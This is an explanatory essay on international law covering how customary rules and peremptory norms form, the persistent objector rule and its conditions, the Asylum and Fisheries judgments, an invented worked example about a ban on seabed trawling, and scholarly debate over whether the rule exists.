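# The persistent objector rule and why it does not exempt states from peremptory norms

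## How custom binds states, and what makes a norm peremptory

Under the persistent objector rule, a state can stay outside a new rule of unwritten international law if it objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. The United Nations' legal experts, and most governments that have commented, think this does not exempt a state from peremptory norms. These norms, also called *jus cogens*, are a small class that includes the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. Both the persistent objector rule and this limit on it depend on how international law comes to bind states, particularly those that never signed anything.

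The world has no legislature, so states make nearly all the law that governs them, mostly through treaties and custom. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (the United Nations' principal court) lists both among the sources of international law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires or allows it. Once formed, it also binds states that had no part in making it.

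The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) is an authoritative recent guide to identifying rules of custom. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes its development. Its conclusions are not binding in themselves, but courts, including the International Court of Justice, treat its findings as having particular value. The Commission itself says that the weight of its conclusions depends above all on how states receive them.

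A treaty may write down a custom that already exists or define one that is still emerging. It may also start a practice that later becomes custom, and the rule can then bind even a state that refused to join the treaty. Courts do not readily conclude that this has happened. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice required practice "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of the states whose interests the rule most affects.

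### The two elements of custom

Anyone who claims that a rule of custom exists has to show a general practice and, separately, that states accept the practice as law. Practice includes physical acts, diplomatic notes, legislation, court rulings, conduct around United Nations resolutions and, in some circumstances, inaction. Acceptance as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, is the conviction behind the practice that the law requires it, permits it or forbids the alternative.

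Neither state practice nor a belief that something is law is enough alone to create a customary rule. To distinguish law from habit, the International Law Commission gives the example of governments rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state. Nobody thinks that omitting the carpet breaks international law. The Commission considers a belief that something is or ought to be law only an aspiration if no practice supports it.

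In the *Asylum* case of 1950, Colombia failed to prove a regional custom. It had sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy in Lima and argued that custom among Latin American states allowed the state granting asylum to classify the fugitive's offence unilaterally and with final effect. The Court found the practice too contradictory, and too often driven by political convenience, to establish such a rule.

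Prohibitions are harder to prove, because the relevant practice is mostly abstention, and states abstain for many reasons. The International Court's predecessor faced this problem in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas. The judges reasoned that even if states had seldom prosecuted foreigners in such circumstances, this would show only that they had held back, not that they felt a duty to do so.

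A customary rule can survive breaches. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that conduct contrary to a rule should generally be treated as a breach of it, not as the sign of a new rule. A state that breaks a rule while pleading an exception within it even strengthens the rule, because pleading an exception presupposes the rule. Governments that torture tend to deny it, and on the Court's reasoning their denials support the ban on torture. No minimum period is required for a customary rule to form, but some time must pass before a general practice can emerge, and the International Law Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom".

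### General does not mean unanimous

The practice behind a rule must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", though the International Law Commission does not specify how many states must take part. A rule may need wide participation in a field where every state acts constantly, such as diplomatic relations, and less where occasions to act are rare. The participating states should reflect the various interests and regions involved, and the practice of those most affected by the rule counts for more. For example, it makes little sense to identify a rule on navigation without considering coastal states and the states under whose flags ships sail. Neither the practice nor *opinio juris* has to be universal. For *opinio juris*, the Commission asks for broad and representative acceptance "together with no or little objection".

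Under conclusion 10, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may serve as evidence that it accepts the practice as law, on two conditions. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, typically because the practice damaged the state's rights or interests. Second, the state must have been in a position to react, meaning it knew of the practice, or must have known because of the publicity around it, and had the time and ability to respond.

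These conditions determine whether a state's silence helps to prove that a rule exists, not whether the rule binds that state. Once other evidence has established the rule, it also binds states whose silence was not evidence of it. A landlocked state that never considered the breadth of the territorial sea (the belt of coastal water under a state's sovereignty) must still respect the twelve miles that its neighbours may claim.

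Rules of "particular" custom apply only within a limited group, which may be a region or as few as two states. Unlike general custom, they require each member of the group to have accepted the practice as law. In the *Asylum* case, Colombia therefore had to prove that the alleged Latin American custom had become binding on Peru.

### The voluntarist's difficulty with silence

Voluntarism is the view that states are bound only by law they have consented to. It is appealing because states are formally equal and have no government above them, and it explains well why a state must perform a treaty it has signed. Custom is harder to explain this way, and the natural voluntarist answer is that a state tacitly consents to a customary rule by staying silent while the rule forms.

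Treating silence as consent is fairly plausible when a government watched a practice develop, knew that it harmed the country's interests, and had years to protest but did not. It is hard to infer consent from the silence of a government that never knew of the practice or had no reason to care about it. A state that came into existence after the rule had formed had no chance to consent or refuse as it developed, yet general custom binds that state too.

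*Opinio juris* raises a further problem for voluntarism. The International Law Commission kept the Latin term partly because it may better convey "legal conviction and not … formal consent". A government that believes it already has a legal duty is not agreeing to take one on. So even the states whose practice gave rise to the rule may never have consented to it in the sense that voluntarism requires.

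The persistent objector rule eases the difficulty somewhat by exempting states that object in time, but it does not help states that stayed silent.

### Derogation and opposability

Two technical terms describe ways in which an existing rule may fail to apply between particular states.

Derogation means setting a norm aside between particular parties, usually by agreement. For example, the customary rule of state immunity normally shields a state from suit in another state's courts. Two states derogate from that rule when they agree by treaty that their courts may hear certain claims against each other. The rule still governs everyone else. Most of international law allows derogation, and states sometimes conclude treaties for that purpose.

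A rule is opposable to a state if others can invoke it against that state. When the rule permitting a twelve-mile territorial sea was emerging, some states that preferred three, four or six miles resisted it. If one of them had become a persistent objector, its neighbours could not have enforced the wider limit against it, but the rule would still have existed and bound all other states. The International Law Commission chose the phrase "not opposable" to mark the objector's exceptional position.

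Derogation therefore normally takes at least two willing parties, whereas a state can contest opposability alone.

### What makes a norm peremptory

The accepted definition of a peremptory norm comes from Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Such a norm is "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a ..." as one that allows no derogation and that only a later norm of general international law of the same character can change. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded. Two governments could not, for instance, make a valid treaty to trade in slaves.

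The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with commentaries, repeats this definition in conclusion 3. The Commission left out the opening words that limited it to "the purposes of the present Convention" because courts had long used the definition outside the law of treaties.

Conclusion 2 describes peremptory norms as reflecting and protecting fundamental values of the international community, applying universally, and ranking above other rules of international law. The Commission infers from their universal application that the persistent objector rule does not apply to them. A lawyer who wants to show that a norm is peremptory need not prove these features and cannot rely on them in place of the criteria, so the gravity of the wrong a norm forbids is not enough to make the norm peremptory.

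The test in conclusion 4 requires states to accept two things about a norm. They must accept it as a norm of general international law, which in practice nearly always means custom, though the Commission leaves open that treaty provisions or general principles of law might also serve. They must also accept that it allows no derogation and that only a later norm of equal rank can modify it. Conclusion 6 treats these as separate requirements. Evidence that states regard torture as unlawful supports the first, but further evidence is needed to show that they believe no group of states may contract out of the ban.

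Many rules become custom without becoming peremptory. State immunity is custom, but states may agree to waive or limit it. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice found that the ban on torture was part of customary international law and had become peremptory. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a United States federal appeals court reasoned that abolition of the death penalty was not even a customary norm, so it could not have become peremptory. At the time, only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had abolished the penalty completely.

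States added the requirement of their own acceptance at the Vienna conference of 1968–69, building on a joint proposal by Finland, Greece and Spain. The Commission's 1966 draft had referred only to a norm "from which no derogation is permitted", without specifying whose opinion mattered. The requirement gives voluntarists some support, because it leaves the choice of peremptory norms to states.

A norm can become peremptory without every state's acceptance. Under conclusion 7 of the International Law Commission's draft conclusions on peremptory norms, acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States" is enough. The chair of the drafting committee at the Vienna conference had likewise explained that "as a whole", in the phrase "international community of States as a whole", did not mean every state. The Commission considers a simple majority too little, but it gives no percentage,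 and it says that numbers alone are not enough because acceptance must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. Campaign groups and other non-state bodies may supply context, but their views do not count towards acceptance. The threshold is high, though its exact level is partly a matter of judgment. A peremptory norm can therefore bind a few governments that dissented from it, which is harder for a voluntarist to accept than custom binding a state that stayed silent.

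An annex to the 2022 conclusions lists eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression;
- the prohibition of genocide;
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict);
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the prohibition of slavery;
- the prohibition of torture;
- the right of self-determination.

The list is open-ended and less conclusive than it looks, because the Commission collected norms it had called peremptory in earlier work without applying its own two-stage test to them. The United Nations General Assembly did not settle the matter either. In December 2022 it decided to continue considering the text at a later session, according to the official history in the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*.

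### Obligations owed to everyone

Peremptory status also affects who may complain of a breach. Ordinarily that is the injured state, but peremptory norms give rise to obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole and whose breach any other state may invoke. In July 2022, the International Court of Justice confirmed that The Gambia had standing to bring a case against Myanmar over alleged genocide, even though the events had not specially affected The Gambia. The obligations in that case ran only among the parties to the Genocide Convention, but the International Law Commission considers that the same principle applies to *erga omnes* obligations generally.

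A state in The Gambia's position can demand that the breach stop and that the offender guarantee not to repeat it, but it can claim reparation only on behalf of the victims. Obligations owed to a whole group of states also extend beyond peremptory norms. For example, duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed are owed to all parties to the law of the sea convention, whether or not those duties are peremptory.

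## How a state becomes a persistent objector

The International Law Commission set out the conditions for becoming a persistent objector in conclusion 15 of its 2018 conclusions on customary international law. Under the first paragraph, a rule cannot be invoked against a state that objected while the rule was "in the process of formation", for as long as the state maintains its objection. The second paragraph requires the objection to be "clearly expressed, made known to other States, and maintained persistently". The third leaves open any question about peremptory norms.

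The Commission presents the persistent objector rule as a narrow exception. General custom has equal force for every state, and no state may exclude itself at will, as the International Court of Justice said in the *North Sea* cases. A state that claims an exemption therefore has to prove that it qualifies. Michael Wood, who prepared the Commission's drafts on custom as its special rapporteur, writes in *Third report on identification of customary international law* (2015) that the objector has to rebut a presumption that the rule binds it.

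A state may object to try to prevent a rule from emerging, to exempt itself if the rule does emerge, or both. If enough states object, the practice never becomes general, so no rule emerges and no state needs an exemption. Persistent objector status matters only when too few states object to prevent the rule.

### The two founding judgments

Lawyers usually trace the persistent objector rule to two judgments that the International Court of Justice gave thirteen months apart. One of them, *Asylum Case (Colombia / Peru)* (1950), concerned Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a politician who took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. He led the American People's Revolutionary Alliance, which Peru's government blamed for a military rebellion on 3 October 1948. The government outlawed the party, and a magistrate ordered the arrest of those accused. Haya de la Torre apparently hid for three months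 before he reached the embassy on 3 January 1949. The ambassador asked Peru to let him leave the country safely, and ten days later announced that Colombia had classified him as a political refugee. Peru disputed the asylum and refused to let him go.

Colombia claimed that its classification of the offence bound Peru. It relied partly on the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which gave the sheltering state the power to classify. Peru had not ratified that convention, and no more than eleven states had. Colombia argued that the convention wrote down an existing Latin American custom, but the Court found no proof of one. The Court added that even if certain Latin American states had such a custom, it "could not be invoked against Peru". In the Court's view, Peru had "repudiated it by refraining from ratifying" the Montevideo conventions of 1933 and 1939, the first to include the rule.

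Colombia had already failed to prove this point, so the Court did not need the remark about Peru to decide it. The remark also concerned a regional custom. Maurizio Ragazzi, whom Wood cites, argues that persistent objection cannot properly arise in such a case because the claimant must show that the other state consented. On his reasoning, Peru did not need an exemption. Peru's conduct would also fit conclusion 15 poorly. James Crawford, whom Wood also cites, wrote that a state does not become a persistent objector simply by failing to ratify a treaty. A government may leave a treaty unratified for reasons unrelated to the rule in dispute, such as a crowded parliamentary timetable.

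Norway's conduct came much closer to persistent objection in *Fisheries (United Kingdom v. Norway)*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1951. British fishermen had stayed out of Norwegian coastal waters for almost three centuries after complaints from the King of Denmark and Norway. They returned in 1906 and came in greater numbers from 1908, with powerful trawlers. Norway seized a British trawler in 1911, and more incidents followed in the 1920s and 1930s. In July 1933 the British government complained about Norway's baselines, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea.

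Two years later, a Norwegian royal decree fixed straight baselines along the northern coast between points on the mainland, islands and rocks. Norway reserved the waters inside these lines and up to four miles beyond them for its own fishermen. It enforced the decree leniently while the governments negotiated. After talks failed in 1948, it arrested many more trawlers, and Britain sued the following year. Britain accepted the four-mile belt but disputed the baselines, because straight lines between outlying points moved the whole zone farther out to sea.

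Britain argued that, except where Norway had a historic title to the waters, no straight baseline could be longer than ten miles. The International Court of Justice found that the ten-mile limit had not become a general rule, because some states used it for lines across the mouths of bays while others used different lengths. The Court added that the limit would in any event appear inapplicable to Norway, which had "always opposed any attempt to apply it to the Norwegian coast".

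Norway would have won without the Court's remark about how a non-existent rule would have applied to it. The Court upheld Norway's method by ten votes to two, largely because the rugged coast called for straight baselines and because other states had long known of the Norwegian system without opposing it. It upheld the particular lines Norway had drawn by eight votes to four.

Giorgio Gaja, whom Wood also cites, points out that the Court described Norway as having opposed attempts to *apply* the ten-mile limit, which suggests that those attempts had failed. Conclusion 15 requires less, since a state that has never resisted enforcement can still qualify by objecting in words. Christian Tomuschat and Jonathan Charney have questioned whether either judgment supports the persistent objector rule, while Maurice Mendelson and Michael Akehurst defend the traditional reading. On either reading, the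 Court did not hold that an objector was exempt from an existing general rule. It also gave little guidance in these judgments on how a state should object, how often, or by when. Some lawyers still doubt that the persistent objector rule exists.

### What counts as an objection

James Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, answers those questions with five criteria: objection, persistence, consistency, timeliness, and maintenance of the objection after the rule has formed. He draws on a six-year study of state practice and case law, and worked from the Commission's 2016 text of conclusion 15, whose first two paragraphs are the same in the 2018 version.

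The first criterion requires a government to object openly. Doubts that ministers share only among themselves do not count, because other states cannot take account of a position they have not heard. The International Law Commission likewise requires the objector to communicate its position internationally and make clear that it rejects the emerging rule or does not intend to be bound by it. Neither Green nor the Commission prescribes a form, so a conference speech or a diplomatic note will do. A government can deny that the rule exists, that it applies to its own country, or both.

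Some writers would accept only objections made on principle. Ted Stein, in a 1985 article that Wood cites, would also allow a state to object out of expediency. Conclusion 15 contains no test of motive, so courts do not have to decide whether a government's stated principles were sincere.

A state can object through statements alone, without acting on them. Green cites British objections to the ban on reprisals against civilians, which are attacks on civilians in response to an enemy's unlawful acts. Requiring physical action would be dangerous here, because a state would have to attack civilians to preserve its claimed right to do so. It would also disadvantage states without the military means to act.

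Green and the Commission agree less clearly on whether a state can object through conduct alone. Green finds that states have not accepted physical acts as a sufficient objection unless explicit statements accompanied them, though acts can add to a pattern of stated objections. The Commission is unclear in its commentary. It writes that a verbal objection suffices "as opposed to physical action", which Green fears some readers will take to mean that acts can never count. Elsewhere in the commentary, it describes a state as objecting by "engaging in an alternative practice", which suggests that silent conduct might be enough. Green's view fits better with the requirement that objections be clear. When a trawler fishes in a protected area, its government may be rejecting the protection, but it may equally be breaking a rule it accepts or failing to control its fleet.

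### How often and how consistently a state must object

A state does not become a persistent objector by protesting once, or a few isolated times. There is no minimum number of protests, and Green accepts that how many are needed depends on the circumstances. The Commission expects a state to repeat its objection when silence might reasonably suggest that it has dropped it. The 2016 commentary gave the example of a conference, attended by the objector, at which other states reaffirm the rule. The Commission does not expect a reaction on every occasion, especially from a state whose position is already well known. Olufemi Elias, in an encyclopedia entry that Wood cites, adds that a state needs more evidence of objection as the practice becomes more widespread and well known.

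Voluntarists hold that states are bound only by rules they consent to. On that view, one clear refusal should be enough, so the requirement to repeat an objection is hard to justify. Green therefore defends the requirement on practical grounds, arguing that it tests whether the government is serious and gives other states more certainty about where they stand.

Green treats consistency as a separate criterion from persistence. A government that rejects a rule at nine meetings and endorses it at the tenth has objected persistently but not consistently, and on Green's account its claim is in doubt. Conclusion 15 mentions only persistence. The Commission's drafting committee explained that "persistently" was meant to cover both ideas, and the commentary confirms this. Green still regrets the omission, because many writers already treat the two requirements as one.

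Green may be slightly stricter than the Commission about consistency. The Commission asks for objections that are consistent overall, "without significant contradictions", whereas Green reports that states have sometimes refused to tolerate even lesser ones. A single explicit statement in favour of the rule seems to be enough to defeat a state's claim to be a persistent objector, and he gives Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines as an example. Silence can also count as inconsistency when other states would have expected a protest. Yet he accepts that a perfect record is not always necessary, citing American objections to a ban on herbicides in war. In *Fisheries*, too, the Court gave little importance to the "few uncertainties or contradictions, real or apparent" that Britain claimed to have found in Norwegian practice.

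These examples are easier to reconcile if endorsing the rule counts more heavily against a state's claim to be a persistent objector than a missed protest or an imprecise statement does. An endorsement gives other states a reason to think that the state accepts the rule, whereas a missed protest may mean little if they all know its position.

### When objection must begin and how long it must last

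A state has to begin objecting before the rule crystallises, meaning before the emerging practice becomes binding custom. Nobody announces when this happens, and a court may identify the moment only years later, when it reviews the practice to decide a dispute. David Colson, quoted by Wood, wrote that the line between objecting to a trend and objecting to settled law is never clear, "except perhaps in retrospect". A government may therefore believe it is resisting a proposed rule when it is already breaking the law.

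The Commission advises states to object as early as possible. Alina Kaczorowska goes further in her textbook, advising governments to react even to developments that matter little to them yet. This is easier for a foreign ministry with a large legal staff than for a small state with one diplomat covering several meetings at once. Green acknowledges that even a vigilant state may object too late. He attributes this to the general uncertainty about when custom forms, which is a problem for courts even when no state has objected.

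Green's fifth criterion is that a state must keep objecting, persistently and consistently, after the rule has crystallised. He lists this separately because some writers overlook it. The Commission likewise makes the exemption last only as long as the objection, and it says expressly that a state must persist both before and after the rule emerges. Green considers the requirement crucial because it gives exempt states repeated occasions to rejoin the general law. He gives the example of Mauritania, which abandoned its position on female genital mutilation.

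### A worked example

Take an invented fishing country, Maravia, and an invented rule against bottom trawling (dragging heavy nets along the seabed) on underwater mountains in the high seas. Maravia's fleet depends on the practice and never stops it.

| Date | Event | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Several states forbid their own ships to trawl there and say that international law should require it. | The rule begins to form. |
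| 2005 | Maravia's delegate tells the United Nations General Assembly that no such rule exists and that Maravia will not accept one. | Objection: clear and known to other states. Timeliness: the rule has not yet formed. |
| 2008 and 2011 | Maravia sends protest notes to the states behind the ban, then votes against a resolution supporting it and explains why. | Persistence: the objection does not rest on one speech. |
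| 2005–2014 | No Maravian minister or delegate endorses the ban. | Consistency: the record contains no contradiction. |
| 2014 | The practice and its acceptance as law become general enough to create a customary rule. | The time for a first objection runs out. |
| 2017 and 2022 | Two conferences reaffirm the ban, and Maravia restates its objection at both. | Maintenance: the objection continues after the rule has formed. |

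In 2024 another state sues after a Maravian ship trawls one of the mountains. The claimant first proves that the ban is customary law. Maravia then has to prove its record of objection, and it can produce the speech, the notes, the explanation of its vote and the two later statements. The court should hold that the ban is not opposable to Maravia. On Green's view, the fleet's continued trawling alone would not have been enough.

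Now suppose that Maravia said nothing until 2015, when its delegate gave the same speech. Even if it made all the same later protests and added more, Maravia would not qualify as a persistent objector, because it first objected a year after the rule had formed. The government might not have known in 2015 that it was too late, since lawyers could still have been arguing about whether the rule existed.

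### What the exemption does and how a state loses it

In the first version of the example, the ban still exists, and the other fishing states can invoke it against each other but not against Maravia. Turkey claimed this kind of exemption during the law of the sea negotiations in 1982, when it said the twelve-mile territorial sea "cannot be claimed vis-à-vis Turkey", according to the record Wood quotes.

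The exemption ends when the state abandons its objection. It may do this expressly, by announcing that it now accepts the rule, or tacitly, by staying silent when circumstances call for it to repeat the objection. Once bound, the state cannot regain the exemption by objecting again, because the new objection would come after the rule had formed.

States may find it hard to maintain an objection. The International Law Commission notes that states which had resisted the twelve-mile limit eventually dropped their objections as part of an overall bargain on the law of the sea. A state can also cast doubt on its objection by joining a treaty that contains the disputed rule. To avoid this, it can attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for that state. The Commission accepts in its guide to reservations that a persistent objector may use one to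 preserve its objection.

### States that object too late

A subsequent objector is a state that first objects to a rule after it has formed. The Commission says that "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule", so a late objection gives no exemption, and conduct based on it breaches the rule. Judge Azevedo likewise wrote in his *Asylum* dissent that occasional denials of an established rule were violations of it. A late objector can campaign for a different rule, but it must comply with the present one until enough states have changed it.

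Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati argued in 2010 for allowing states to withdraw from some customary rules after those rules have formed, and Laurence Helfer has compared such an exit with withdrawal from treaties. The comparison has some force, because a government can leave many treaties by giving notice, even though it expressly agreed to them. It seems odd that it could not leave an unwritten rule to which it never agreed. But a state with a free right of exit could benefit from other countries' compliance for decades and leave as soon as the rule became burdensome. Green supports the deadline for objecting because it keeps the law stable and limits the number of exceptions.

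### States that did not yet exist

The deadline is hardest to justify for a state that became independent after the rule had formed. The prevailing view is that older custom still binds it. It can become a persistent objector only to rules still forming after its independence, and if it protests against an older rule, it is a subsequent objector.

Unlike custom, a colonial power's treaties generally do not bind its former colonies after independence, under the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties. But the convention preserves any duty that international law imposes on the new state independently of a treaty, including duties under custom. A former colony may therefore refuse a treaty and still be bound by a customary rule with the same content.

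Many countries are in this position. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 today, and many of the later members were colonies when older customary rules took shape. Their governments complained that colonial powers had made those rules, sometimes to protect interests acquired through colonial rule. The dispute was especially sharp over foreign-owned property. Capital-exporting states maintained that custom required full compensation when a government nationalised foreign companies, but many newly independent states rejected that standard in the 1960s and 1970s.

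Defenders of the prevailing view point out that new states also rely on older custom, such as the rules that protect their territory and ambassadors, and usually do not want to give those rules up. If each new state could choose among the rules, its neighbours would have to negotiate even the most basic matters with it from the beginning. Some defenders add that a country accepts existing law when it joins the community of states. But this consent is weak, because a colony's only alternative was to remain a colony.

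The argument from stability is stronger. It gives a good reason why general custom should bind new states, but it does not show that they are treated equally. Norway dissolved its union with Sweden only in 1905, yet in its 1935 decree it could cite royal decrees on its waters going back to 1812. A former colony rarely has a comparable record of its own. New states can join with others to change an old rule, but this takes time and many allies, while a persistent objector is exempt from the start and needs no one's agreement.

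In the trawling example, suppose a neighbour of Maravia becomes independent in 2016. It has the same kind of fleet and the same reasons for opposing the ban, and it objects on the day of independence. The ban binds the neighbour but not Maravia, solely because Maravia was already a state in 2005.

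## Whether the persistent objector rule exists and what purpose it serves

Some international lawyers doubt that the persistent objector rule exists. They can point out that the International Court of Justice decided both *Asylum* and *Fisheries* on other grounds, and that few governments have relied on the rule since. If the rule does not exist, general custom binds every state regardless of its objections, and peremptory norms need no special exception.

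### The search for examples

Ted Stein searched the literature for his 1985 article and, apart from those two cases, found no author who could name a state claiming or granting an exemption as a persistent objector. He noted that even in *Fisheries*, Britain and Norway had supported the idea by citing only a few scholars and no state practice. Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor who had opposed the rule since 1971, wrote in 2014 that it "has never been invoked in state practice".

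D'Amato was wrong about that. In 2005, Vietnamese nationals were suing American companies in New York over exposure to Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in the Vietnam War. The United States government told the court that, even if custom had come to forbid chemical herbicides in war, its persistent and consistent public statements made it a persistent objector. Patrick Dumberry's *Incoherent and Ineffective* (2010) records this claim and several other American ones, although Dumberry is a critic of the rule.

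Scholars disagree widely about how much more practice there is. Maurice Mendelson wrote in 1998 that there was "quite a wealth" of it and that others had not looked hard enough. Bradley and Gulati, in *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010), reported essentially no instances since the two judgments.

Green takes a position between these two after his six-year survey. He found more than enough examples of states invoking the rule and recognising that an objector is exempt to conclude that the rule exists, particularly because many courts and most scholars also endorse it. He also found that states use the rule more in this century than before, but still not much. He thinks the International Law Commission slightly overstated this when it wrote that states invoke and recognise the rule "quite frequently".

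Any count of persistent objectors depends partly on what qualifies as using the rule. Stein asked whether a state could be a persistent objector if it never called itself one. Elias, in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law* (1991), answers that only the evidence of dissent should matter. A survey based on that evidence will find more objectors than one limited to governments that cite the rule by name. It is also unclear which objectors meet the rule's conditions. Shelly Aviv Yeini, in *The Persistent Objector Doctrine*, points out that scholars have not discussed which kinds of contradiction in a state's record disqualify it.

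The small number of examples is weak evidence against the persistent objector rule, because its conditions are strict and a government can often argue more simply that the supposed custom never became law. After the International Committee of the Red Cross listed a ban on severe environmental damage in war as custom, the United States used both arguments. It replied in a 2006 letter that it was not simply a persistent objector, because the ban had not become custom.

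Bradley and Gulati find it puzzling that states hardly ever invoke the rule. States often make reservations to treaties, which are the closest equivalent. But a state can make a reservation in a single document when it joins a treaty, while a persistent objector has to keep objecting for years and then prove that it did. One would therefore expect far fewer persistent objections than reservations.

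### Whether objectors hold out

Jonathan Charney, another American law professor, argued in 1985 that objection does not work for long. He wrote that supporters of the rule had cited no case in which a state effectively kept its objector status after the new rule had become well accepted. Pierre-Marie Dupuy reached a similar view in 1991, calling the effectiveness of persistent objection a myth.

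One of Charney's examples is Japan, which from the 1960s resisted Pacific neighbours' claims to exclusive fishing rights out to twelve miles. The governments settled their differences through agreements that deliberately left the legality of the claims unclear, and Japan eventually accepted the zones.

Several defenders of the rule, including Michael Akehurst and the French theorist Prosper Weil, concede that objectors tend to give in. Gennady Danilenko replied in 1993 that this confuses whether an objector gives in with whether it had a legal right to refuse. Other states may pressure it into accepting a new rule that it was legally entitled to reject. The distinction is sound, since people also give up legal rights under pressure, but the exemption may be worth little to a state that cannot withstand such pressure.

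Elias also disputes Charney's reading of the examples. He argues that until Japan accepted the fishing zones, nobody could say it fished there only with the coastal states' permission, and those states had to bargain with Japan to keep its boats out. Japan became bound when it stopped objecting, which is how the rule should work.

Elias's account of the American dispute over tuna is less convincing. The United States denied that coastal states controlled migratory tuna, and imposed trade embargoes on states that acted against its boats. In 1987 it signed a treaty with twelve Pacific island states that let American vessels fish for tuna in parts of the South Pacific. Elias suggests that the American interest had prevailed. That may be true, but because the treaty followed embargoes, it is at least as good evidence of economic power as of a legal exemption.

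In other cases, Elias argues that there was no settled rule for states to be exempt from. In the dispute over nationalised property, Charney treated Western governments' demand for full compensation as an objection that had failed to protect them from less generous standards. Elias replies that states had not agreed on any general standard. On this view, the dispute is evidence neither against the persistent objector rule nor for it.

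He concedes that the sceptics have one case, South Africa's defence of apartheid, in which a state's objection failed against settled law. But the ban on apartheid is peremptory, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary custom, as Dumberry himself accepts.

Some scepticism about the persistent objector rule amounts to support for an exception to it. Maarten Bos, whom Elias discusses, argued that a state may be bound despite its objection when a rule protects a value of overpowering weight. Supporters of the persistent objector rule can accept this and still hold that a state can exempt itself from, for example, a rule on fishing limits by persistently objecting to it.

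### What governments and the Commission said

According to Green, a substantial minority of International Law Commission members doubted in the debates of 2015 and 2016 that the rule existed, or thought too little practice supported it for it to be included. Some preferred to call it a "doctrine" or a "theory". The Commission settled on the heading "Persistent objector" for conclusion 15, without the word "rule", although it used that word repeatedly in its commentary.

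The argument continued when the International Law Commission took up the final draft in 2018. Shinya Murase maintained that persistent objection concerned the application of custom, not its identification, and so fell outside the project. Georg Nolte answered that applying the exemption still required identifying it. Pavel Šturma noted that few International Court cases dealt with the rule, but he thought it had enough support among states for ordinary custom. He was willing to join a consensus, partly because the draft now left the question of peremptory norms open.

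Governments were much less divided. Green found that no state had expressed concern about the rule in its submissions to the Commission. Switzerland endorsed the concept but reported that it had never invoked a persistent objection itself. Wood (2016), however, reports some concern in the General Assembly's legal committee in *Fourth report on identification of customary international law*. Almost every delegation that addressed the matter supported including the rule, but some feared that it would destabilise custom or let states avoid their obligations. Their worry about the rule's possible effects differs from D'Amato's complaint.

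If the persistent objector rule is itself a rule of custom, government support is not enough to establish it, because custom also requires practice. Green's examples therefore matter, though they are few. Together with government support, they make it more likely than not that the rule exists, at least for ordinary custom. They do not show that it has often changed the outcome of a dispute.

### Consent, vetoes and open disagreement

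Lawyers began to write about the rule only after the two judgments. Gerald Fitzmaurice, legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, wrote in 1953 that *Fisheries* let a state opt out of a rule before it crystallised but not afterwards. The American Law Institute did not mention the persistent objector rule in its 1965 restatement of foreign relations law, but included it in the 1987 edition.

Supporters gave different reasons for the persistent objector rule. Some earlier writers had thought that custom needed the agreement of every state concerned. This was conceivable while a few powers made most of the law, but as the number of states grew, it would have given each of them a veto. Humphrey Waldock, an Oxford professor, proposed a solution in lectures published in the early 1960s. He said that a rule could form despite the opposition of one or a few states, but would not bind those states.

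Akehurst argued in the 1970s that the persistent objector rule was better than the alternatives. If a single dissenter could block a rule, states would hardly ever create one. If new rules bound dissenters, custom would amount to majority voting, and states would never agree on how large the majority should be or how much each vote should count. The Commission's threshold for peremptory norms leaves the same questions open.

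Other writers based the rule on consent. Ian Brownlie, who appears to have coined the term "persistent objector" in his 1966 textbook, said the exemption exists because custom ultimately depends on the consent of states. Weil called the rule the "acid test of custom's voluntarist nature". In 1992 a United States federal appeals court compared a persistent objector to a state that has not joined a treaty.

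These explanations conflict more than they first appear to. Waldock argued against a consent-based view of custom and wanted lawyers to presume that a state accepted a rule unless it could prove its opposition. Bradley and Gulati conclude that the persistent objector rule may have been part of an effort to make international law less consensual, because it let the majority go ahead without the dissenters.

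The rule also serves to bring disagreement into the open. An objector has to tell other states where it stands, and they can then decide whether to change the proposed rule or proceed without the objector's support. Charney, despite his scepticism, thought the real function of the persistent objector rule was to force states to accommodate one another's interests while the law was developing.

Stein expected objection to become more common because states were increasingly making law in multilateral meetings, where a government could see a rule forming and record its dissent through a vote, an explanation of its position or a refusal to ratify. He also noticed the United States' frustration with a United Nations process it could not control. Bradley and Gulati reported 25 years later that predictions of more frequent use had not come true. Green later found that use is growing, which suggests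 that Stein was right to expect an increase, though it came late and started from very little.

### The case for allowing states to leave later

Bradley and Gulati ask why states may exempt themselves from a rule by objecting before it forms but not by objecting afterwards. Even treaties on grave subjects allow withdrawal. A state can leave the Geneva Conventions with a year's notice and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

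Bradley and Gulati found that several prominent writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries allowed states to withdraw from at least some customary rules. The Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, for example, thought that a country could abolish the immunities of ambassadors if it announced this publicly. The stricter view, which does not allow withdrawal, took hold around the height of European imperialism, they argue, possibly because Western governments wanted to bind new states to rules they had already made.

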